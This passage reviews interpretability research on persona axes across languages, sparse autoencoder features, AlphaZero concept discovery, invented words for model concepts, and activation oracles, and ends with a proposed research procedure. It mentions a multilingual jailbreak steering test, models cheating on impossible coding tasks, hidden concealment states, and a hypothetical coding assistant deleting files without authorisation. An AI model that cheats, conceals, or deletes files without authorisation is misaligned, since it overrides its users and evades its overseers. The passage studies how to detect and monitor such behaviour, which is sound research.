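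A different list of personas can give a different first component. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used personas that included refusal, frustration, Chinese and Indian culture, and emoji use, and its first component ran from refusal to frustration. Even if refusal counts as assistant-like, that component is at best a partial match for the Assistant Axis.

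### One axis or many?

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They used 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated. Across the 30 other languages, cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

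Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. Correcting for that much noise would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. No native speakers checked the translations, so poor ones could still have lowered the figure.

Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one (a correlation of 0.77). Languages that the model splits into more tokens per character had axes less similar to the English one, and this correlation was even stronger (−0.88). Both relationships remained when the researchers analysed them together. Some of the difference may therefore come from averaging activations over small fragments of words.

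Chinese did not fit the pattern. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one, even though Chinese is common on the web and the developer of Qwen is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant may be more rule-bound in Chinese, partly because Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in that language. Their evidence includes "adherence" being among the words most associated with the assistant end, but a single word is weak evidence.

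The same word analysis suggests that the axes share a meaning. In nearly every language, the word that best matched the assistant end was a noun such as "recommendations" or "policies". At the other end, the tool often returned Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever", which fits the contrast between practical and literary writing. It also returned German erotic words for most languages, so the details of these lists deserve some scepticism.

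The English axis also worked in other languages. In a jailbreak test across nine languages, steering toward the assistant reduced harmful answers from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting, and it usually made little difference whether the axis came from English or from the language in use. Steering away had a small effect, raising the rate to at most 58%. The language's own axis gave a rate 2.1 percentage points higher than the English axis on average, which is a small difference in absolute terms but less so relative to that effect.

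These results fit a family of related directions better than one universal axis. Even Swahili's similarity of 0.378 is far higher than two unrelated directions would have, but only about 14% of the Swahili axis, by squared length, lies along the English one. The study used the difference of means throughout, so it doesn't show whether assistant-likeness is the first component in any language other than English.

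Activation capping depends on where ordinary answers fall on the axis as well as on the axis's direction. When Qwen was given no role, its average reading fell below the limit set for English in all 30 other languages. A cap designed to catch the model slipping out of character in English would therefore also alter its normal behaviour in Spanish, and would have the largest effect in the languages with the least text on the web.

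## Looking for axes without a human list

Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis without a theory of personality, but they still had to write a list of 275 roles. Other methods need no list of roles, traits or emotions. Before using such a method, a researcher has to decide what would make an axis the model's own.

### Three criteria that can disagree

An axis could count as the model's own if it explains the most variance in the activations, has the largest effect on behaviour, or gives the simplest description. The simplest description is usually the one that uses the fewest non-zero numbers for each text.

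The invented model with four emotion words shows how these criteria can disagree. Joy was at (2, 1) on pleasantness and arousal, calm at (2, −1), fear at (−2, 1) and gloom at (−2, −1). Suppose that the model double-checks its work more often when arousal is high, and that pleasantness makes no difference.

| Criterion | Axes it selects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most variance | pleasantness | it accounts for 80% of the variance |
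| Largest effect | arousal | it alone changes how often the model double-checks |
| Simplest description | joy–gloom and calm–fear | each word needs one number instead of two |

Joy and gloom are exact opposites, so they lie on one line through the centre, and calm and fear lie on another. Joy is therefore 1 on the joy–gloom axis and 0 on the calm–fear axis.

Even a single criterion can rank the same axes in two ways. Suppose that in some model, one unit of pleasantness changes a behaviour by 1, one unit of arousal changes it by 1.5, and pleasantness typically varies twice as much as arousal. Arousal then has more effect per unit, but pleasantness accounts for more of the differences in ordinary behaviour (2 against 1.5). A researcher who wants to control the model would care about the effect per unit, while one who wants to explain its everyday behaviour would care about the usual range.

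### Why variance cannot settle the axes

Principal components and factors both approximate a table of activations *X*, with one row per text, as a product of scores *F* and loadings *L*:

*X* ≈ *FL*ᵀ

A rotation *R* has the property that *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing when multiplied. A researcher can therefore rotate both the scores and the loadings and get the same approximation:

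(*FR*)(*LR*)ᵀ = *FRR*ᵀ*L*ᵀ = *FL*ᵀ

In the four-word model, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes their shares of the variance from 80% and 20% to 50% each, but together they still account for all of it. The variance identifies the plane the words lie in, but any two perpendicular axes in that plane fit equally well.

Principal component analysis picks the pair of axes whose first axis captures the most variance. Factor analysts often rotate the axes until each item loads strongly on only a few factors, which is a version of the simplicity criterion. Both rules are conventions, and neither gives a reason to think that the model computes with the chosen axes. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as which direction in the plane changes the model's behaviour.

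### Sampling many answers to one prompt

A researcher can sample many answers to the same prompt and look for the main differences between them without listing any concepts. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers from a model to one prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch, with fairly high randomness. They averaged the activations over each answer at the next-to-last layer and computed the first two principal components.

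To name a component, they steered the model in both directions along it and had Llama 3 8B describe the difference between the two texts in one word. For the launch message, steering along one component produced "Hey Team!" in one direction and "Greetings esteemed colleagues" in the other, and Llama labeled the difference "formality".

Eight people then listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. A component counted as a match if its label was close enough in meaning to a control someone had listed, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched, compared with 35.3% in DeepSeek-7B-Chat. When the researchers analysed only the text of the answers, using a separate program that turns text into points, 38.4% of the components matched.

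Qwen's activations therefore seem to organise style in a way that the words alone do not. But each person asked for about four controls, or around 31 requests per prompt, and a general label such as "formality" could easily match one of them. A useful baseline would be how often the labels for one prompt match the requests for another. The result also depends on how loosely a program matches the words. In one run, requiring an identical word lowered the match rate from 62.5% to 25%.

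Human concepts still enter when Llama names the components, because it has to give each one a single English word whether or not any word fits. They also enter the scoring, which counts a component as a success only if it matches a concept people already had. DeepSeek's leading components mostly reflected formatting and structure. Mallavarapu and Gu treat this as a failure, which is reasonable if the aim is to give users style controls. But by the variance criterion, the method did find DeepSeek's own leading axis on these prompts, which is formatting.

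Here too, explaining variance was different from having a strong effect: in preliminary experiments, the components steered the model less strongly than vectors made by contrasting examples of a chosen style. Mallavarapu and Gu mention a method by Andrew Mack and colleagues that starts from the effect instead, searching for changes to a model's internals that bring out distinct behaviours.

Without a list of concepts, the main human influence on the search is the choice of prompts. Most of the 20 prompts asked for descriptions, dialogue, personal reflections or workplace messages, so style was nearly all that could vary. A researcher interested in safety could instead sample many attempts at an impossible programming task, on which the model sometimes cheats. The components would show how those attempts differ, and the researcher could then test whether any of the differences affect cheating.

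### Sparse features and their names

Sparse autoencoders apply the simplicity criterion, since only a few features can be active at once. After the features are found, a language model describes each one in human words, based on texts that activate it. In the usual procedure, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), another language model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Good predictions show that the description fits, but not that the feature functions as a unit in the model being studied.

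If the features belonged to the model itself, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did.

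Removing the unstable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of the unstable features more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation, while descriptions of the stable ones more often mentioned phrases or groups of related meanings. This is mild evidence that features people find meaningful are also more dependable.

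Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are different choices of axes for the same region of activation space, which is the rotation problem again. They support this with a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one autoencoder, which worked about as well in another. They also found that the unstable features of different autoencoders span similar spaces. This is weaker evidence, because each space effectively takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, and two spaces that large would overlap a great deal by chance.

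Other studies found less agreement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders with different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. It also cites studies in which simple classifiers detected concepts better than sparse features did, and difference-of-means vectors steered models better. Those comparisons favour methods that are given the concept in advance, so they don't show that such methods are better at finding an unknown one.

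A feature can also be repeatable without being real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check the results against the truth. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If rare features of a real model are as hard to recover, autoencoders would be a poor way to find a state that a model rarely enters, such as one that precedes concealment.

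The same researchers trained autoencoders on real activations while holding some parts at or near random values. These did about as well as fully trained ones on three common tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders are less random than they sound. In one version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The result is so far stronger evidence against the tests than against the features. A good score on all three tests doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own axes.

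### Chess concepts that nobody had named

Chess allows a stricter test because a useful concept should help someone find better moves, whatever the concept is called. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. A system can therefore develop human-like concepts because they suit the task, without human examples to copy.

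The match may not extend to every part of a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. A researcher who tested only an early layer could conclude that the model thinks about chess much as people do.

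Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

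*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

where *z*⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activation on a worse one. Many vectors can satisfy this condition. The researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring sign, which tends to make most of them zero. They thus combined an effect on play with simplicity, and variance had no role in choosing the vector.

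The researchers next tested whether each candidate vector could be taught. They found other positions that fitted the vector and used them to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then kept only vectors that could be reconstructed better using directions derived from AlphaZero's games than using directions derived from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

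Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. One concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice, such as giving up the queen for a long-term advantage.

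The players may have learned partly to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have settled the question. The researchers used such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. Training on positions from one concept improved its results more than training on random positions did, even when it was tested on random positions. Some of the benefit was therefore not specific to the concept, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

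Human concepts enter late in this procedure. The researchers explained the new vectors using familiar ideas such as control of space, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. But the concepts had passed the filters before the researchers described them, and the grandmasters learned from examples without any labels, so a misleading name could not have changed either result.

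Language models have no equivalent of winning a game, but the teaching test could be adapted. Researchers could show a second model examples from both ends of an unnamed axis and ask it to predict the first model's behaviour in new situations. If the second model predicts better than it does after seeing random examples, the axis carries usable information, even if no one can name it.

### New words for machine concepts

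Grandmasters can learn from examples, but people who oversee a model also need to talk about what they find. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a 2017 OpenAI model whose activity roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. The name makes it easy to assume that the unit works like human sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

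An obvious objection is that ordinary language can describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true, but think long descriptions are hard to combine, just as it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house". The same problem makes Lin's operational labels awkward to use. A new word is shorter and doesn't imply a human trait, but someone still has to find out what it refers to.

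The word can also be part of the model's vocabulary. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma 3 4B for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They adjusted each new word's embedding until prompts that used the word to request an answer produced responses like those in 2,100 training examples, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples.

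The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant and tested its explanations by using them in place of the words. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap, compared with 25% for the first one-word synonym.

Some synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym because it works for both models but makes little sense to people.

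Other synonyms may have a simpler explanation. Each new word started with the embedding of an existing word, and Gemma's synonyms may partly reflect that starting word instead of what the new word had come to mean. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for answers that often use "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

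"Lack" also suggests a risk in how sparse features get their names. If one language model writes the description and another tests it, the description could work well for both models and still mislead a person. People should therefore take the prediction test too, at least for features that matter to a conclusion.

These experiments usually start from human concepts, because people decide what the new word should do. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), for example, uses a trained word as a removable label for an unwanted behaviour specified in advance. The best exception in Hewitt and colleagues' study is a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The researchers defined this concept by a measurement, without describing the answers themselves. Prompting with the new word produced such answers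 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

To get closer to a machine concept, a researcher could first find an unlabelled component, then train a new word on texts from one end of it. The researcher could combine this word with ordinary language, for instance to ask for an answer that has less of the new quality but is equally polite.

### Describing activations in plain text

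Some recent methods train a language model to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Their training includes answering classification questions and predicting the text around an activation. A researcher can ask an open question, such as what the model under study is planning, without building a separate probe for each possible plan.

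*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, rather than from the part of the activation the researcher cares about. If the text is about an eviction notice, the oracle may reply "desperate", as any reader would, even if the model has no separate representation of desperation. To detect this, researchers can give the text alone to another model and see whether it answers equally well.

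An oracle can also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the concepts present in an activation from those the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle that never mentions concealment is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't concealing anything.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a description and another to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method uses no questions or labels, and nobody specifies which concepts to look for, so the descriptions can include things the researchers didn't expect.

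But these methods have to pass everything through text. If an axis has no short description, the two models can approximate it with familiar words, leave it out, or use words in an unusual way, as Gemma did with "lack". The methods therefore seem better at translating activations into existing concepts than at finding new axes. That is still useful, since an overseer may need to know when a familiar concept appears in an unexpected place.

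A better place to look for new axes could be the information that the descriptions leave out. A researcher could subtract each rebuilt activation from the original and compute the principal components of what remains. A large component that recurs in new data would be a direction missing from the descriptions. It might only reflect poor training of the second model, so the researcher would need to test whether it affects behaviour.

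There may be a lot to find. According to Anthropic's summary of a July 2026 study, carried in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, Claude had a small set of representations it could report on, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". This finding concerns what Claude itself can report, and a separately trained model may be able to describe more.

### An order of work

The order of the steps matters because a name influences what people look for next. Suppose a company wants to know what happens in its coding assistant before it deletes files without authorisation.

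1. **Search without labels.** Researchers collect a few thousand sessions and set half aside. In the other half, they look for axes with methods that use different criteria, such as principal components and sparse features. They repeat the search with new random starts and new samples of sessions. If individual directions change but the space they span does not, they keep the space and don't name the directions.

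2. **Fix the predictions.** Before anyone names an axis, the researchers write down which of the reserved sessions should score high on it and how a push along it should change the rate of deletions. They also fix the layer and the strength of the push, since searching over both can make almost any direction look effective.

3. **Compare frameworks.** They measure how much of each axis different sets of directions can reproduce. The human sets could include emotions and Big Five traits. Other sets could include the assistant behaviours in Contreras's questionnaire, Peiris's features of situations, and plain properties of text such as length and formatting. Each set should have the same number of directions, because a larger set reproduces more of any axis by chance. For the random baseline, the researchers can repeatedly split the same sessions into two arbitrary groups and subtract one average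 from the other. This gives directions with a realistic spread, whereas a purely random direction would be too easy to beat.

4. **Intervene on new data.** They push the model by the same amount along the unlabelled axis, the closest human direction and several random ones, in tasks that played no part in the search. Then they remove the human part of the unlabelled axis and push along the remainder.

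This last comparison uses the same kind of subtraction as the test proposed earlier for the "desperate" vector. If the human direction changes the rate of deletions and the remainder does not, the human word is the better label, and the new axis adds nothing for this behaviour. If only the remainder changes the rate, a monitor built on the human word would miss the cause. The effect of steering may not be proportional to its strength, so the researchers should test several strengths and check that the model still writes sensibly at each.

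The new tasks should also differ from the old ones in ways that matter for deployment, including the user's language. Even the Assistant Axis points in a substantially different direction in Swahili than in English, so researchers may need to search again in other languages for an axis that passes every test on English sessions.
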